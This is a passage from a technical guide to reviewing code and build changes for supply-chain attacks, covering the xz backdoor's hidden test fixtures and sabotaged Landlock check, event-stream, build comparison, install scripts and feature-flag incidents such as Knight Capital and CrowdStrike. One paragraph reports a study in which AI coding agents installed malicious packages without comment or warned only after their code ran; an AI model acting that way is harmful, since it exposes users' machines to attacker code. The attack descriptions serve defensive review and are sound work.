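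It would have helped at that point to search the source code for the function named in valgrind's report, and to build the same version from Git to see whether the errors remained. They should have disappeared, because the macro file that started the payload's extraction was only in the release archive. Both checks are fairly easy and neither requires suspecting anyone, so maintainers can reasonably do them for any memory error that appears only in packaged builds.

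Freund alerted Debian and a private list of distributions on 28 March, and Debian went back to an older version that day. His public report came 34 days after the release of 5.6.0. By then the backdoored versions had reached mostly pre-release systems, including Fedora 40's beta. Collin published clean releases on 29 May.

### What each reader could have seen

The table shows what was available to a person reviewing the commits, someone packaging xz for a distribution, and a reviewer model that receives only text diffs.

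| Evidence | Reviewer of the commits | Distribution packager | Model with text diffs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| `.gitignore` line, 15 February | the line | the line, if they read the repository | the line |
| The two fixtures, 23 February | names, description and bytes | names, description and bytes | names and description |
| Altered `build-to-host.m4` | nothing | full text | nothing |
| Lines added to the `Makefile` | nothing | full text, once `configure` had run in a package build | nothing |
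| Changed fixtures, 9 March | Jia Tan's explanation and the new bytes | the new bytes, in 5.6.1 | Jia Tan's explanation |
| Valgrind errors and slow logins | bug reports | both, on a test machine | nothing |

The packager had all the pieces, but the altered macro file was among many legitimate ones that were also missing from the repository, and its extra lines looked much like the rest of a hard-to-read build script. The section "Comparing the released package with the reviewed source" covers how to find such files.

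A reviewer model given only text diffs would have seen little of the test files beyond their names. Augment Code and CodeRabbit drop `.xz` files by default, so their reviewers would not have seen even the names of those files.

Tools for opening files would have been of limited help. If the model had tried to decompress `bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz`, it would have got an error, as expected for a file labelled corrupt. The other fixture decompresses normally. The model could probably have done no better than to comment that nobody had explained how to recreate these files, and the same comment would have applied to much of the folder.

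### Why a compression library needs broken files

A decompression program regularly receives damaged files, and sometimes files built to crash it. It has to reject them without crashing or using up the machine's memory. The surest way to test this is to keep a collection of broken files and run the program on every one.

Debian's *xz, .lzma, and .lz Test Files* reproduces the README for xz's test files, which sorts them by name. Files whose names start with `good-` must decompress, and those starting with `bad-` must produce an error. Most of the descriptions are precise. For example, `bad-0-empty-truncated.xz` is a valid file without its last byte. In `bad-3-index-uncomp-overflow.xz`, the recorded sizes add up to exactly 2^64 bytes, more than the format allows. Versions of the library up to 5.2.6 didn't detect the overflow, and `xz -l`, the command that lists a file's contents, showed the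 file's size as zero. Another test file can crash `xz -l` in version 5.0.3 and earlier. Deleting these files would make it easier for old bugs to return.

Many of the test files have no source in the usual sense. According to the README, people made them in a hex editor, which changes individual bytes, and "there is no better 'source code' than the files themselves". That statement was true and predates Jia Tan's arrival, but it also gave reviewers a reason not to ask where a new file came from.

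A ban on binary files would not solve this. NetBSD, another operating system, stores many of the same fixtures in base64, which encodes any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The encoded files count as text and would pass the ban, but they are no easier to understand.

Some binary fixtures could be replaced with code that a reviewer can read. For example, a test can cut the last byte off a valid file and pass the result to the decompressor. This works for simple damage but is less attractive for a file from a bug report, where every byte might matter.

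Collin left the malicious fixtures in the Git history. He points out that they are harmless without the code that triggered them, which was never in the repository. The fixtures could do nothing until a build step opened them, so a check that looks only at their contents misses whether the build opens them.

### Checking where a fixture came from

Git can show who added a file, when, and what reason they gave. For xz, this history would have looked unremarkable, because a maintainer with more than a year of commit access had added some tests shortly before a release. Lins and colleagues discuss requiring a second person to approve changes to important branches. That person would have seen the same unreadable bytes, so approval helps only if they ask for something they can verify.

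Later changes to a test fixture often deserve more attention than its first appearance. A file that captures one kind of damage should rarely need to change, and several of NetBSD's copies still carry dates from 2010. The fixtures that hid the xz payload changed two weeks after they were added. Jia Tan said that the originals came from random data on one machine, and that a constant seed (a fixed starting number for the random generator) would make them easier to reproduce.

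That explanation sounded like normal practice in xz. The project's test program *create_compress_files.c*, as packaged by Debian, uses a constant seed so that every system produces identical files. Its seed and code are both in the repository, so a reviewer can run the program and compare the output. The right response to Jia Tan's message was to ask for the seed and the code. No honest program could have produced those fixtures, because they contained a compressed and scrambled object file of nearly 89,000 bytes, and any program that did produce them would have had to include that data in a file people could read.

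The README does this for two ARM64 fixtures by giving the exact commands that recreate them. It also warns that versions of xz newer than 5.4 may produce different output, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean tampering. Hand-edited files and recordings of real traffic will fail the check too, but the person who adds such a file can state which valid file it started from and which bytes they changed. For example, the README describes one fixture as differing from a named good file only in the last byte of its checksum. A reviewer can confirm this in seconds with `cmp`, a command that compares two files byte by byte.

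The entry for `bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz` was vaguer. It said, correctly, that the file had three parts and that the compressed data in the middle one was corrupt, so a reviewer who compared the file with its description would have found no fault. Checking exactly which bytes were corrupt would have shown that somebody had swapped values throughout the middle part.

A persuasive commit message is weak evidence that a test file is harmless. *xz 5.6.1 "good" tests* (oogali, 2024) lists Jia Tan's commits for another fixture, which tests code for RISC-V processors. The reasons given in the commits include complete test coverage of one source file and a search for possible bugs in shift operations. Tukaani's review nevertheless counts the later changes to the RISC-V fixtures among the backdoor commits, and Collin wants any replacements to come with a generator program. oogali decoded the file and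 found neither a complete program nor text. A legitimate fixture of this kind could look the same, so the file's purpose is still unclear.

### Checking what reads it

The next step is to find which test uses the fixture. Freund wrote that no test in 5.6.0 used the two files. Collin's notes seem to contradict him, because the script `test_files.sh` selects fixtures by name pattern and tries to decompress each one, so adding a file is enough to have it tested. The two accounts probably describe different things, since no test mentioned `bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz` by name until early March, according to Bachmeyer, but the general script would have picked it up from the start.

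Both fixtures met the general test's requirements, since one decompressed and the other gave an error. The test checked nothing else in them. It is more useful to ask the author what bug in the program this file would catch that the others would not. Requiring an answer can't be a strict rule, because nearly the whole folder depends on the general script. Projects that use *fuzzing*, where a tool generates thousands of inputs to find crashes, may also have many fixtures that nobody can explain individually.

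The strongest evidence comes from watching which build step opens the file. On Linux, the tool `strace` can record every file that a command and its child processes open. For `postage`, the whole check takes a few lines:

```sh
git log --follow --stat -- tests/parcel.bin
git grep -n "parcel.bin"
strace -f -e trace=%file -o configure.log ./configure
strace -f -e trace=%file -o make.log make
grep "parcel.bin" configure.log make.log
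```

The first command shows who changed the fixture and why. The second finds the tests and build scripts that mention it. The last should print nothing, because the tests haven't run yet. If it prints a line, somebody needs to find the command responsible and explain it.

In a package build of xz 5.6.0, the log for `configure` would have shown a search through every file in the source folder, followed by further reads of the two fixtures. Both names would have appeared again in the log for `make`. Searching the build scripts for the fixture names would have missed the connection, because the altered macro file located its fixture by the file's contents and did not include its name. The name appeared in the `Makefile` that `configure` generated, so the search is worth repeating after `configure` runs.

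The check has to run on the build that produces the released package, using the release archive and the real packaging command. Tracing a developer's build of xz from Git would have shown nothing suspicious.

Some builds have good reasons to open test data. CPython can run parts of Python's test suite, such as *test lzma*, during its build to measure which parts of the program are busiest, then use the results to compile a faster version. Its developers excluded some of the compression tests from this stage because they took too long and probably didn't help. `make dist` also opens every fixture it packs into the archive. A team can list such exceptions by command and file, and review any change to the list.

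A second method needs no tracing tool. The reviewer builds the unchanged package twice and confirms that the compiled files are identical, to make sure recorded dates or folder names don't already cause differences. The reviewer then empties every fixture, builds again and compares the results. Test data shouldn't affect the compiled files, so any difference needs an explanation. xz would have produced a backdoored library with the original fixtures and a clean one with the emptied fixtures. The reviewer restores the fixtures before running `make check`.

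A reader commenting on *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024), a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, argued that the weakness was a build step's access to test inputs. The commenter suggested preventing that access with tools such as Bazel, which makes each build step declare the files it needs. This seems right for the xz case, because the step that compiles `liblzma` would have had to list a corrupt test file among its inputs, where a reviewer could see it. But moving an old project to such a tool is a lot of work. Emptying the fixtures for one build gives some of the same protection and takes only build time.

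### The event-stream case

Test data can also reach a running program without involving the build. The best-known example is the 2018 case of `event-stream`, a popular JavaScript package. As the case is usually told, a new maintainer added a small package called `flatmap-stream` as a dependency. A later version of `flatmap-stream` contained encrypted code in a file of test data, and its main program file contained a few extra instructions to read and decrypt that code.

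The decryption key came from outside the package. When npm, JavaScript's package manager, runs a project's scripts, it passes them the project's description in an environment variable. The added code used that description as the key, and only the description of Copay, a bitcoin wallet, worked. The decrypted code was meant to steal bitcoin. In other projects, decryption failed and the program carried on as usual.

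A reviewer who tried the package in an empty project would have seen nothing harmful, and reading the test data would not have helped without the key. But the package's attempt to read the file was still visible. A package's ordinary code has little reason to open its own test folder, even if it can't decrypt what it finds there. For packages like this, the `strace` check should cover the running program as well as the build. Packages that ship a demonstration mode or keep default data in a badly named folder are likely to cause false alarms.

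### What Scorecard's binary check covers

OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, publishes Scorecard, a tool that grades projects on their security practices. One of its checks, Binary-Artifacts, looks for generated executables in the source repository. Scorecard's documentation lists compiled C and C++ code, Java `.class` files, Python `.pyc` files and minified JavaScript as examples of what programming tools can generate. Scorecard rates the risk as high because nobody can review such code, and recommends deleting the files and building from source.

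The check deliberately excludes generated source code and generated documentation. According to a copy of the documentation published by the security company Checkmarx, generated source code is often hard for outside tools to detect, and generated documentation carries less risk because people read it and can judge it in context.

Compressed test data isn't an executable, so the xz repository could probably have received full marks on this check with both fixtures in place. If Jia Tan had committed the hidden object file openly, it would have been a clear target for the check, and, as *The xz attack shell script* notes, it would have looked suspicious to people too. The encrypted block in a data file in the event-stream case would probably have escaped the check as well. A good score means that Scorecard found no executables in the repository, which is useful to know but doesn't show whether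 the fixtures are safe.

A project can partly close the gap by keeping a short list of its binary fixtures, with each file's purpose, the command or description that explains its contents, and the test that opens it. A CI job can then reject any change that adds or alters a binary file without updating the list. The job can find these files with `git diff --numstat`, which prints dashes instead of line counts for binary files. The command shows line counts for base64 fixtures because they are text, so the job should also treat every new file in the fixture folder as binary.

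## Checking build scripts and compile-time macros

A build script can also weaken a program without hidden data, by leaving part of the source code out of the build. Jia Tan also did this to xz, in a public commit two days after the release of version 5.6.0.

### How a build decides what to compile

Operating systems differ in the features they offer, so many C projects begin each build with a series of *feature tests*. For each one, `configure` writes a program of a few lines that uses the feature and tries to compile it. CMake, a newer tool that does much the same job, works this way too. If the compiler accepts the program, the feature counts as present and the build defines a macro for it. The project's own code then contains something like this:

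```c
#ifdef HAVE_LINUX_LANDLOCK
    give_up_file_access();
#endif
```

Without the macro, the preprocessor removes the middle line.

Feature tests often fail. Red Hat Bugzilla's *Consider building with --disable-sandbox* quotes some of xz's `configure` output from Fedora's build server. The script checks for several kinds of *sandbox*, a feature that restricts what a running program may do. It reports "no" for `cap_rights_limit` and `pledge`, which belong to other operating systems, and "yes" for Linux's Landlock. The two failures are harmless and the build correctly continues after them, but a broken test produces the same "no" as a missing feature.

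The test result also describes the build machine, which may not be the machine that runs the program. Fedora's build server supports Landlock, so every copy of the package contains the Landlock code, including copies that run in containers on kernels without it. A commenter on the bug report wants xz to check again when it starts, and to continue without the sandbox if Landlock is unavailable.

A reviewer may have to read four files to follow one of these decisions. `configure.ac` names a test, a macro file holds the shell code that runs it, `config.h` records the result, and a C file includes or omits a few lines depending on that result. This is manageable in a project the size of `postage`, but no reviewer can read all of the Linux kernel's 200,000-plus lines of build code to judge one change.

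Tools help less with build scripts than with ordinary code. Pappas and Gazzillo blame the number of special-purpose languages in a build and the layers of scripts that generate other scripts. One participant at an industry meeting on software supply chains said that "build scripts is where everyone has blind spots" (*S3C2 Summit 2025-03*, 2025). According to the meeting's notes, *call-graph analysis*, which maps which functions in a program call each other, does not work on build scripts at all.

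### A stray dot in the Landlock test

Landlock lets a program give up some of its own access to files and the network, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock* (2026). This suits a decompression program because an attacker who uses a malicious file to exploit a bug and take over the program gets only the access it kept.

Until February 2024, xz's CMake test for Landlock only checked that the header file `linux/landlock.h` existed. On 26 February, Jia Tan replaced it with a small test program that also used the necessary system calls. The commit message said that the old test wrongly assumed the header was enough. That was a fair criticism, because a system can have the header without supporting the calls. These are three of the added lines:

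```diff
+        #include <sys/prctl.h>
+.
+        void my_sandbox(void)
```

The dot in the middle is not valid C, so the test program fails to compile on every machine. CMake then treats Landlock as missing and builds xz without the sandbox.

sjw (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported the dot on 30 March, the day after Freund's public warning, and credited people who had commented on the commit on GitHub. Collin (2024) fixed it that afternoon with a patch that replaced the dot with a blank line. His commit message said of the check, "It never enabled it." In the same mailing-list thread, Velvindron (2024) used `git blame`, which shows the commit that last changed each line, to trace the dot to Jia Tan's commit 328c52da. Collin's later review, published by Tukaani, also says that the dot sabotaged the detection.

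The dot probably did little practical damage. Only version 5.6.1 contained it, and it affected only the CMake build, which no distribution used for xz as far as sjw knew. The same commit also changed the test in `configure`, but sjw could not reproduce the problem there.

Unlike the altered macro file, the dot appeared in plain text in both the repository and the diff. But it was easy to miss. David Andersen wrote in a reply to a post by Anderson that he had looked at the diff expecting something evil and still hadn't seen the dot.

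The diff did not show the result of the test. A reviewer could have found that by running CMake on both versions on a Linux machine that supports Landlock:

| | Before the commit | After the commit |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the test | `HAVE_LINUX_LANDLOCK_H` found | `HAVE_LINUX_LANDLOCK` not found |
| Landlock macro for the compiler | `HAVE_LINUX_LANDLOCK_H` | none |
| Landlock code in the program | present | absent |

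The commit also renamed the macro, so the old name disappeared and the new one appeared with a "no". A script that only looked for answers changing from yes to no would have missed the problem. The comparison has to cover every name, including those that exist in only one version.

Even with both lists, a reviewer might have accepted the "no", since the new test was stricter according to the commit message. The compiler's error message would have shown a syntax error at the dot, whereas if a feature is really missing, the compiler reports an unknown header or name. Since version 3.26, CMake has recorded the compiler's output and exit code for each of these tests in `CMakeConfigureLog.yaml`, along with the line of the build script that ran the test.

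Running the finished program gives no warning either. According to Collin's review, xz deliberately works without a sandbox on kernels that don't support one, because otherwise it would not run on them.

### Making a broken test stop the build

sjw noted that the failure was silent only if the build options didn't insist on the sandbox. xz's CMake build accepts `landlock` as a value for its sandbox option, as well as the general `ON`. A CI job on a recent Linux system that asked for `landlock` by name would have failed on the day of the commit.

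For most projects, the easiest protection is probably to list the features that the released program must have and have one CI job require each of them. In *Autoconf and m4*, epa (2024) suggests something similar, a default build that requires most of the optional parts, with `configure` kept for people who need more flexibility. Somebody has to maintain the list, and a feature missing from it can still disappear.

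Others wanted the build tools to catch the error themselves. *Consider hardening check_c_source_compiles* is a request to Kitware, the company behind CMake, to make a syntax error in a feature test stop the build. Jacquin, in *Modules:CheckSourceCompiles*, drafted a change that first runs the compiler in a mode that only checks the code. The draft covers C and C++, doubles the number of compiler runs for those tests, and is marked as not ready to merge.

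Bauzac-Stehly (2024), in *Add a syntax check to code snippets*, asked the Autoconf project to consider the same protection. When the discussion raised the time this would add to `configure`, Nilsson (2024) answered that the extra check only has to run after a test has failed. The later changelog for Autoconf 2.73, as Belka (2026) quotes it, doesn't mention such a check.

A syntax-only check may have bigger problems than speed. A C compiler in this mode still opens the headers that a program includes, so a test for a header that the machine lacks will fail. The tool would have to work out from the error whether the test was broken or the header was missing. It would also miss an accidental misspelling of a function's name, which is valid syntax but makes the test fail on every machine. Comparing the results catches both syntax errors and misspelled names.

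Build scripts that carry on after an error are common, and AI agents write more of them. Ghammam and Almukhtar found 364 problems in the build files that agents had made worse, and 63 were cases of missing error handling. The most common problem, with 97 cases, was wildcards in package versions, which let the same build file fetch a different package later. Their tool reads each build file separately, so it can find a wildcard but can't follow a feature test into the C code that depends on it.

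### Foreman and phase isolation

Comparing feature tests would not have exposed the xz fixtures, because the attack depended on one build step reading files that belonged to another, not on a changed test result. To prevent this, Pappas and Gazzillo propose *phase isolation*, which divides the work into phases such as configure, compile, test and release, and lets each phase access only the files it needs.

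Their prototype, Foreman, is 177 lines of Python. It reads a JSON specification, written by hand, that lists the command for each phase and the files that phase must not touch. Foreman records each file's last access time before and after running a phase. If the time has moved forward, it counts the file as accessed by that phase. It then logs any accesses that break the specification's rules.

The specification for xz had one restriction, which forbade the compile phase, where `make` runs, from accessing anything in `tests/files/`. Foreman built the backdoored version and printed two warnings, one for each fixture that held the payload. The rule isn't specific to the attack, so a developer who had never heard of the backdoor could have written it.

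Still, this is a proof of concept on one case, and the researchers already knew where the payload was. They plan to test the idea on a collection of safe and compromised projects. Until they do, nobody knows how many attacks it would miss or how often it would raise false alarms.

The paper gives one hint about false alarms. Pappas and Gazzillo didn't restrict the configure phase, because `configure` accessed the test files anyway in their build and they expected dozens of false alarms. But some of those alarms might have been genuine, because the attacker's search of the source folder would have accessed every fixture. Running Foreman on a clean version of xz would show how many of the accesses were part of the normal build, but the paper doesn't report such a run.

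Access times can also miss reads. By default, Linux updates a file's access time only if the file has changed since the last recorded access, or if that access is more than a day old. If `configure` has just read a fixture, `make` can read it again without updating the access time. It's therefore better to mount the disk with the `strictatime` option, which makes Linux record every access, or to use `strace` as in the previous section. Unlike access times, `strace` also identifies the process that opened the file.

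Foreman doesn't yet distinguish between reading a file and writing to it. This matters for attacks like the one on SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, in which the build edited the company's source code. A compile phase has to read source code, so a useful rule would allow reading but forbid changes. Pappas and Gazzillo plan to add that distinction, along with checks on environment variables and on the commands each phase runs. They also want to derive the specification automatically, because a mistake in a handwritten one can hide an attack.

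Phase isolation would not have caught the dot in the Landlock test. Every phase opened only the files it was supposed to open.

### Comparing two builds

A reviewer can combine these ideas by building a project before and after a change and comparing what happened. For `postage`, the first part takes a short script:

```sh
for rev in main proposed; do
  git worktree add --detach ../check-$rev $rev
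  ( cd ../check-$rev
    autoreconf -i
    ./configure > features.txt
    make V=1 > commands.txt )
done
diff ../check-main/features.txt ../check-proposed/features.txt
diff ../check-main/config.h     ../check-proposed/config.h
diff ../check-main/commands.txt ../check-proposed/commands.txt
```

The script runs whatever the proposed change has put into the build, so it belongs on a disposable machine with no passwords or keys on it.

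Both builds should use the same tools and start in empty folders. A new version of a tool can change the settings by itself. For example, the Autoconf beta announced in February selects C23, the newest version of the C language, whenever the compiler supports it (GNU Autoconf, 2026). CMake's feature-test commands run each test once and save the result, as Scivision's *CMake configure log CMakeConfigureLog.yaml* explains, so a second run in the same folder may reuse a result from before the change.

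The comparison then has five steps:

1. Compare the results of the feature tests. For `configure`, these are the printed answers and the macros in `config.h`. For CMake, they are in the configure log. This usually takes minutes, because nothing has to compile except the test programs. The comparison is only as good as the machine, however. On a machine without Landlock, both versions of xz's test would have answered "no" and the lists would have hidden the sabotage. The best choice is a machine set up like the one that builds releases.

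2. Compare the compiler commands. `make V=1` prints them in full in projects that use Automake, and CMake can write them to a file named `compile_commands.json`. Compiler options can add protections to the finished program, according to OpenSSF's *Compiler Options Hardening Guide for C and C++*. If a change drops one, the program still builds and its tests will probably still pass. This step takes two full builds, and the logs can be long, though most of their lines should be identical. It misses commands that a script runs without printing them.

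3. Compare the preprocessed source. Running a compiler command with `-E -P` in place of `-c`, and sending the output to a text file, gives the C code after the preprocessor has applied every macro. A block that an `#ifdef` has removed then shows up as missing lines. One file can expand to thousands of lines because it includes its headers, so this is best kept for files that use a macro whose value has changed. The output covers only one combination of settings, and most projects have far too many to build them all (see "Tracing configuration values and feature flags to the code they switch on"). This step would also have missed the code that the xz payload sent straight to the compiler, since the files on disk hadn't changed.

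4. Record the files that each phase opens, and compare the two lists. The `strace` commands from the previous section do this, at the cost of a noticeably slower build. Names of temporary files change from run to run, so the lists need some cleaning first. A comparison reveals only new behaviour. If the older build already read a fixture, both lists contain it, so the first comparison in any project should be against a written rule like Foreman's.

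5. Build without a network connection. The reviewer downloads the packages first, then runs the build with `unshare -r -n make`, which cuts a command off from the network on most Linux systems. A build that fails was fetching something, and the reviewer can find out what. Some builds quietly use an older local copy when a download fails, so a successful build doesn't prove that nothing tried to connect. Nor does an offline build protect against code that is already in the folder. The xz payload needed no network.

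Most source code changes don't need all these steps. A team can run the first two automatically whenever a change touches a build script, a macro file or a feature test, and use the others when something looks odd. Each line in the comparison should have an explanation in the change. A message such as "Fix feature test" is not enough, because it doesn't give the reason a feature has disappeared.

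Many differences will be innocent. Compilers become stricter over time, and a sloppy test program that used to compile with a warning may start to fail, which disables a feature the system still has. Fedora developers used a modified version of GCC to look for such cases before tightening its rules. In one exchange about them, Florian explained that a particular test's result would not change because another error already made it fail. These accidents are a good reason to run the comparison even when nobody suspects tampering.

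### Packages that run code during installation

A C build mostly runs the project's own scripts, but a build or installation in Python, JavaScript or Rust can also run scripts from downloaded packages, and a reviewer of the project rarely sees those scripts. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes two ways such packages become malicious. In a *build compromise*, an attacker tampers with the tools, scripts or dependencies that produce the package. In a *publishing compromise*, the attacker steals a maintainer's credentials and uploads a malicious package directly. Reading the build scripts in a project's repository can help only with a build compromise.

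Most Python users install a *wheel*, a ready-made package. Building a wheel can run arbitrary Python from `setup.py` or other build hooks, according to *No Snake Oil* (2026). If no wheel exists for a user's system, that code runs on the user's machine. Attackers often exploit this. In 370 malicious Python packages, *Unveiling Malicious Logic* (2025) counted 155 instances of code placed in `setup.py` to run during installation, compared with 25 that ran when a program first loaded the package.

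*CHASE* (2026) describes a typical example, the package `ethereim`, whose name is one letter away from the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Its `setup.py` checked for Windows, decrypted hidden code that downloaded more code, and then completed the normal installation. Someone who tried the package on Linux would have seen nothing wrong. Reading `setup.py` would have been more useful, because an installer has very little reason to decrypt anything.

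JavaScript packages can define a `postinstall` script, which npm runs after installing them. Rust packages can include a program named `build.rs`, which Cargo, Rust's build tool, compiles and runs before it compiles the package itself. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested AI coding agents with malicious packages that used these two mechanisms. Claude Opus refused to install packages from an outside server, but it installed those from the same machine and warned about them only after their code had run. Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.5 installed the packages without comment in both cases. A reviewer model that builds a change to test it runs the same risk, so it too should use a disposable machine.

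Some package managers can skip these scripts. `npm ci --ignore-scripts` installs JavaScript packages without running their install scripts, and `pip install --only-binary :all:` accepts only wheels, so no `setup.py` runs. Packages that need to compile something during installation may then fail to install or not work, and a team has to review and allow those individually. There are often few enough of them to make this review worthwhile.

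Rust has no equally simple switch. Besides `build.rs`, it has *procedural macros*, which are small programs that write code during compilation. *Cargo security wishlist* (2026) points out that both can do anything on the build machine that the user can. The Rust Project has set a goal of running build scripts in a sandbox that blocks access to files, the network and other programs unless the user allows it. According to a reply to Justus in *Build Security*, a discussion among Rust developers, the idea already has formal approval but still needs someone to build it. For now, an experimental setting lets people plug in their own sandbox. A tool named `cargo-sandbox` appeared on Docs.rs in June 2026, but its version number, 0.0.0, suggests that the work is at an early stage.

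Even a finished sandbox would leave gaps. According to another post in *Build Security*, people on Rust's security side don't want to treat the compiler as a barrier against untrusted code. A more modest proposal, *Separating fetching from building for better security*, would have Cargo download everything first and then build with the network off, much like the fifth step above. A reply objects that malicious code could run during the tests instead, which usually follow the build and often need a network. Some procedural macros also connect to a database while they run, so an offline build would break them.

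A post in *Build Security* (2026) warns that opening a Rust project in an editor can execute its code, because the editor may run build scripts and procedural macros in the background to check the code it displays. Some editors prompt for permission when they open a new project. For an unfamiliar change, it is safer to refuse and read the diff in a web browser.

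## Tracing configuration values and feature flags to the code they switch on

Unlike a macro, a feature flag leaves both branches in the finished program, and somebody can switch between them by editing one line in a file or clicking a button on a web page. *Configuration Validation with Large Language Models* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that developers at Meta commit thousands of configuration changes a day and change configuration more often than code.

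Since a diff usually shows either the code or the setting, the reviewer has to trace the other one.

### From changed code to its settings

The three-line change to `price()` in the first section made the function read the flag `new_rates`. Suppose `postage` now also lets environment variables override individual settings, and its lookup function works like this:

```c
int enabled(const char *name) {
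    const char *value = getenv(env_name(name));  /* POSTAGE_NEW_RATES */
    if (!value) value = from_file(name);         /* the settings file */
    return value && strcmp(value, "on") == 0;    /* otherwise off */
}
```

The reviewer first lists every setting that the changed code reads, by searching for the project's lookup functions (here `enabled`, `setting` and C's standard `getenv`) in the changed lines and in the functions they call. The diff contains one lookup. It also brings back into use `new_price()`, an unchanged function left over from a trial last year, which calls `setting("fuel_surcharge")`, so there are two settings to trace.

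The reviewer then follows each value to where it takes effect, because the program may alter it on the way. *Who is in Charge here?* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traced 705 settings, a random fifth of those in the default configuration files of ten large systems, until each reached a branch or left the program through an outside function. Only 237 of them (34%) took effect without the program first comparing or combining them with another value. MySQL, for example, takes the largest of three numbers as the size of one of its buffers, so setting a page size below 4,096 bytes does not shrink that buffer.

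The reviewer next needs the default and the overrides, in order of precedence. It is best to get these from the lookup function, since documentation can be out of date. In `postage`, an environment variable overrides the settings file, and the flag is off if neither sets it. Reading the configuration files alone is unreliable. *$\lambda_A$* (2026) ran an automatic checker on 835 configuration files for AI agents, then looked closely at 50 of the errors it reported. Of these, 23 were false alarms, because Python code or an environment variable supplied the value missing from the file.

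The reviewer can now work out the value for each environment where the program runs. These include staging, a copy of the service for testing releases, and production, the version customers use.

| Environment | Environment variable | Settings file | Function that sets the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's laptop | none | `off` | `old_price` |
| CI tests | none | `off` | `old_price` |
| Staging | none | `on` | `new_price` |
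| Production | `on` | `off` | `new_price` |

The production value comes from the line `POSTAGE_NEW_RATES=on` in `deploy/production.env`, which someone added for last year's trial and forgot. The line has had no effect since the trial ended, because no code read the flag. If the team merges the change, every customer will pay the new price from the next deployment, although `settings.ini` sets the flag to `off` and the author probably believes it is off.

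Having the program print its values is safer than working them out by hand. In Git, `git config --list --show-origin` prints each setting and the file it came from. A similar command in `postage` would take an afternoon to write and would have exposed the forgotten variable immediately. The command has to run in the same environment as the service, or it will report the wrong values.

Finally, the reviewer needs to see both branches with the values filled in. A reviewer model needs the table, the text of `old_price()` and `new_price()`, and a worked result in its context. Suppose a 500-gram parcel costs 420 cents under the old rates. Under the new rates it costs 390 cents plus the fuel surcharge, which is 60 cents on staging. Nobody has set `fuel_surcharge` in production, so the program uses the default of 0 and charges 390 cents instead of the intended 450.

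The table also shows that the CI tests only exercise `old_price()`, so a passing run says nothing about the code customers will use. Running the tests once with each value fixes that:

```sh
POSTAGE_NEW_RATES=off make check
POSTAGE_NEW_RATES=on  make check
```

A correctly resolved value can still be a bad one. Luo and colleagues describe a size limit in the HBase database that was set to its recommended default of 1 MB. It worked until a cluster had to recover from hundreds of log files at once. The data then exceeded the limit, and the cluster crashed. A reviewer who read both branches would have learned that the program fails above the limit, but not how much data to expect.

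### From a changed setting to the code that reads it

Suppose the team deletes the forgotten variable, merges the change and sets the surcharge. Six months later somebody proposes to launch the new prices by changing `new_rates` from `off` to `on` in production's settings file. The trace now runs the other way:

1. Search for the key in every version of the program that is still running, ignoring capital letters: `git grep -in "new_rates" v1.4 v1.5`. This also finds `POSTAGE_NEW_RATES`, which a case-sensitive search would miss.
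2. Open each place that reads the key and note which code will start to run and which will stop.
3. Check that no override cancels the new value. If one does, the change will have no effect now and may take effect by surprise when somebody removes the override.
4. Find out when the newly active code last ran, and whether anyone has changed the code around it since.
5. Search for the functions that the flag switches between, here `old_price` and `new_price`.

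In this example, the search finds two files that read the key: `price.c`, and `label.c`, which prints the price on the parcel label. Both look correct. The fifth step finds a problem in `refund.c`, which calls `old_price()` directly without checking the flag. A customer who pays 450 cents and returns the parcel would get 420 back. Searching for the key could not have found this problem because `refund.c` doesn't read the key.

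### Knight Capital's reused flag

The 2012 accident at Knight Capital shows why the search has to cover every running version of the code. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the accident in detail.

Knight stopped using a trading feature called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 it moved the part of that code that counted how many shares an order had already traded, and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme, and reused Power Peg's old flag to activate it. Knight intended the new code to replace Power Peg, but a technician didn't install it on one of the eight servers.

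On 1 August, orders carrying the flag triggered the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Without a working counter, Power Peg didn't stop when an order was complete. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight lost over $460 million, slightly more than Nejati and colleagues report, and later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (SEC, 2013).

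If the new version no longer contained Power Peg, as Knight intended, a search of its code would have found only the new use of the flag. The old use was in the version still running on the eighth server. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the other seven servers, and Power Peg started there too, because orders still carried the flag. A team that undoes a change like this should turn the flag off before it restores the old code.

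Before the market opened, Knight's system also sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have caught the missed server. Giving the flag a new name would also have helped, because the old code would never have checked for it.

### CrowdStrike and Cloudflare: data files that crashed their readers

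Knight's flag had two possible values. Other configuration files hold long lists of data, and the code that reads them is written for data of a certain size and structure. Two of the largest outages of recent years were accidents, like the Knight case, and began when a file did not have the size or structure the code was written for.

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs partly inside the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Between releases, the company sends data files several times to update the software's detection rules. One of these updates caused a widespread outage on 19 July 2024, as CrowdStrike acknowledges in *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024).

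CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between a definitions file, which listed 21 inputs for one type of rule, and the code, which supplied only 20. For months this did no harm, because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never needed the missing value. The 12 automated test cases used wildcards there too. The July update contained the first rule that required a particular value in that position. The software looked for a 21st input, read past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows.

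CrowdStrike describes such rules as "configuration data; it is not code". That describes the file accurately, but the update still made the program take a path it had never taken before. An automatic validator had approved the update by comparing it with the definitions file, which was wrong. A reviewer who traced the new rule to the code that reads it might have noticed that the code supplied only 20 inputs. CrowdStrike has since added a build-time check that the number of inputs in the definitions file matches the number the code supplies, and tests that use a real value in every position.

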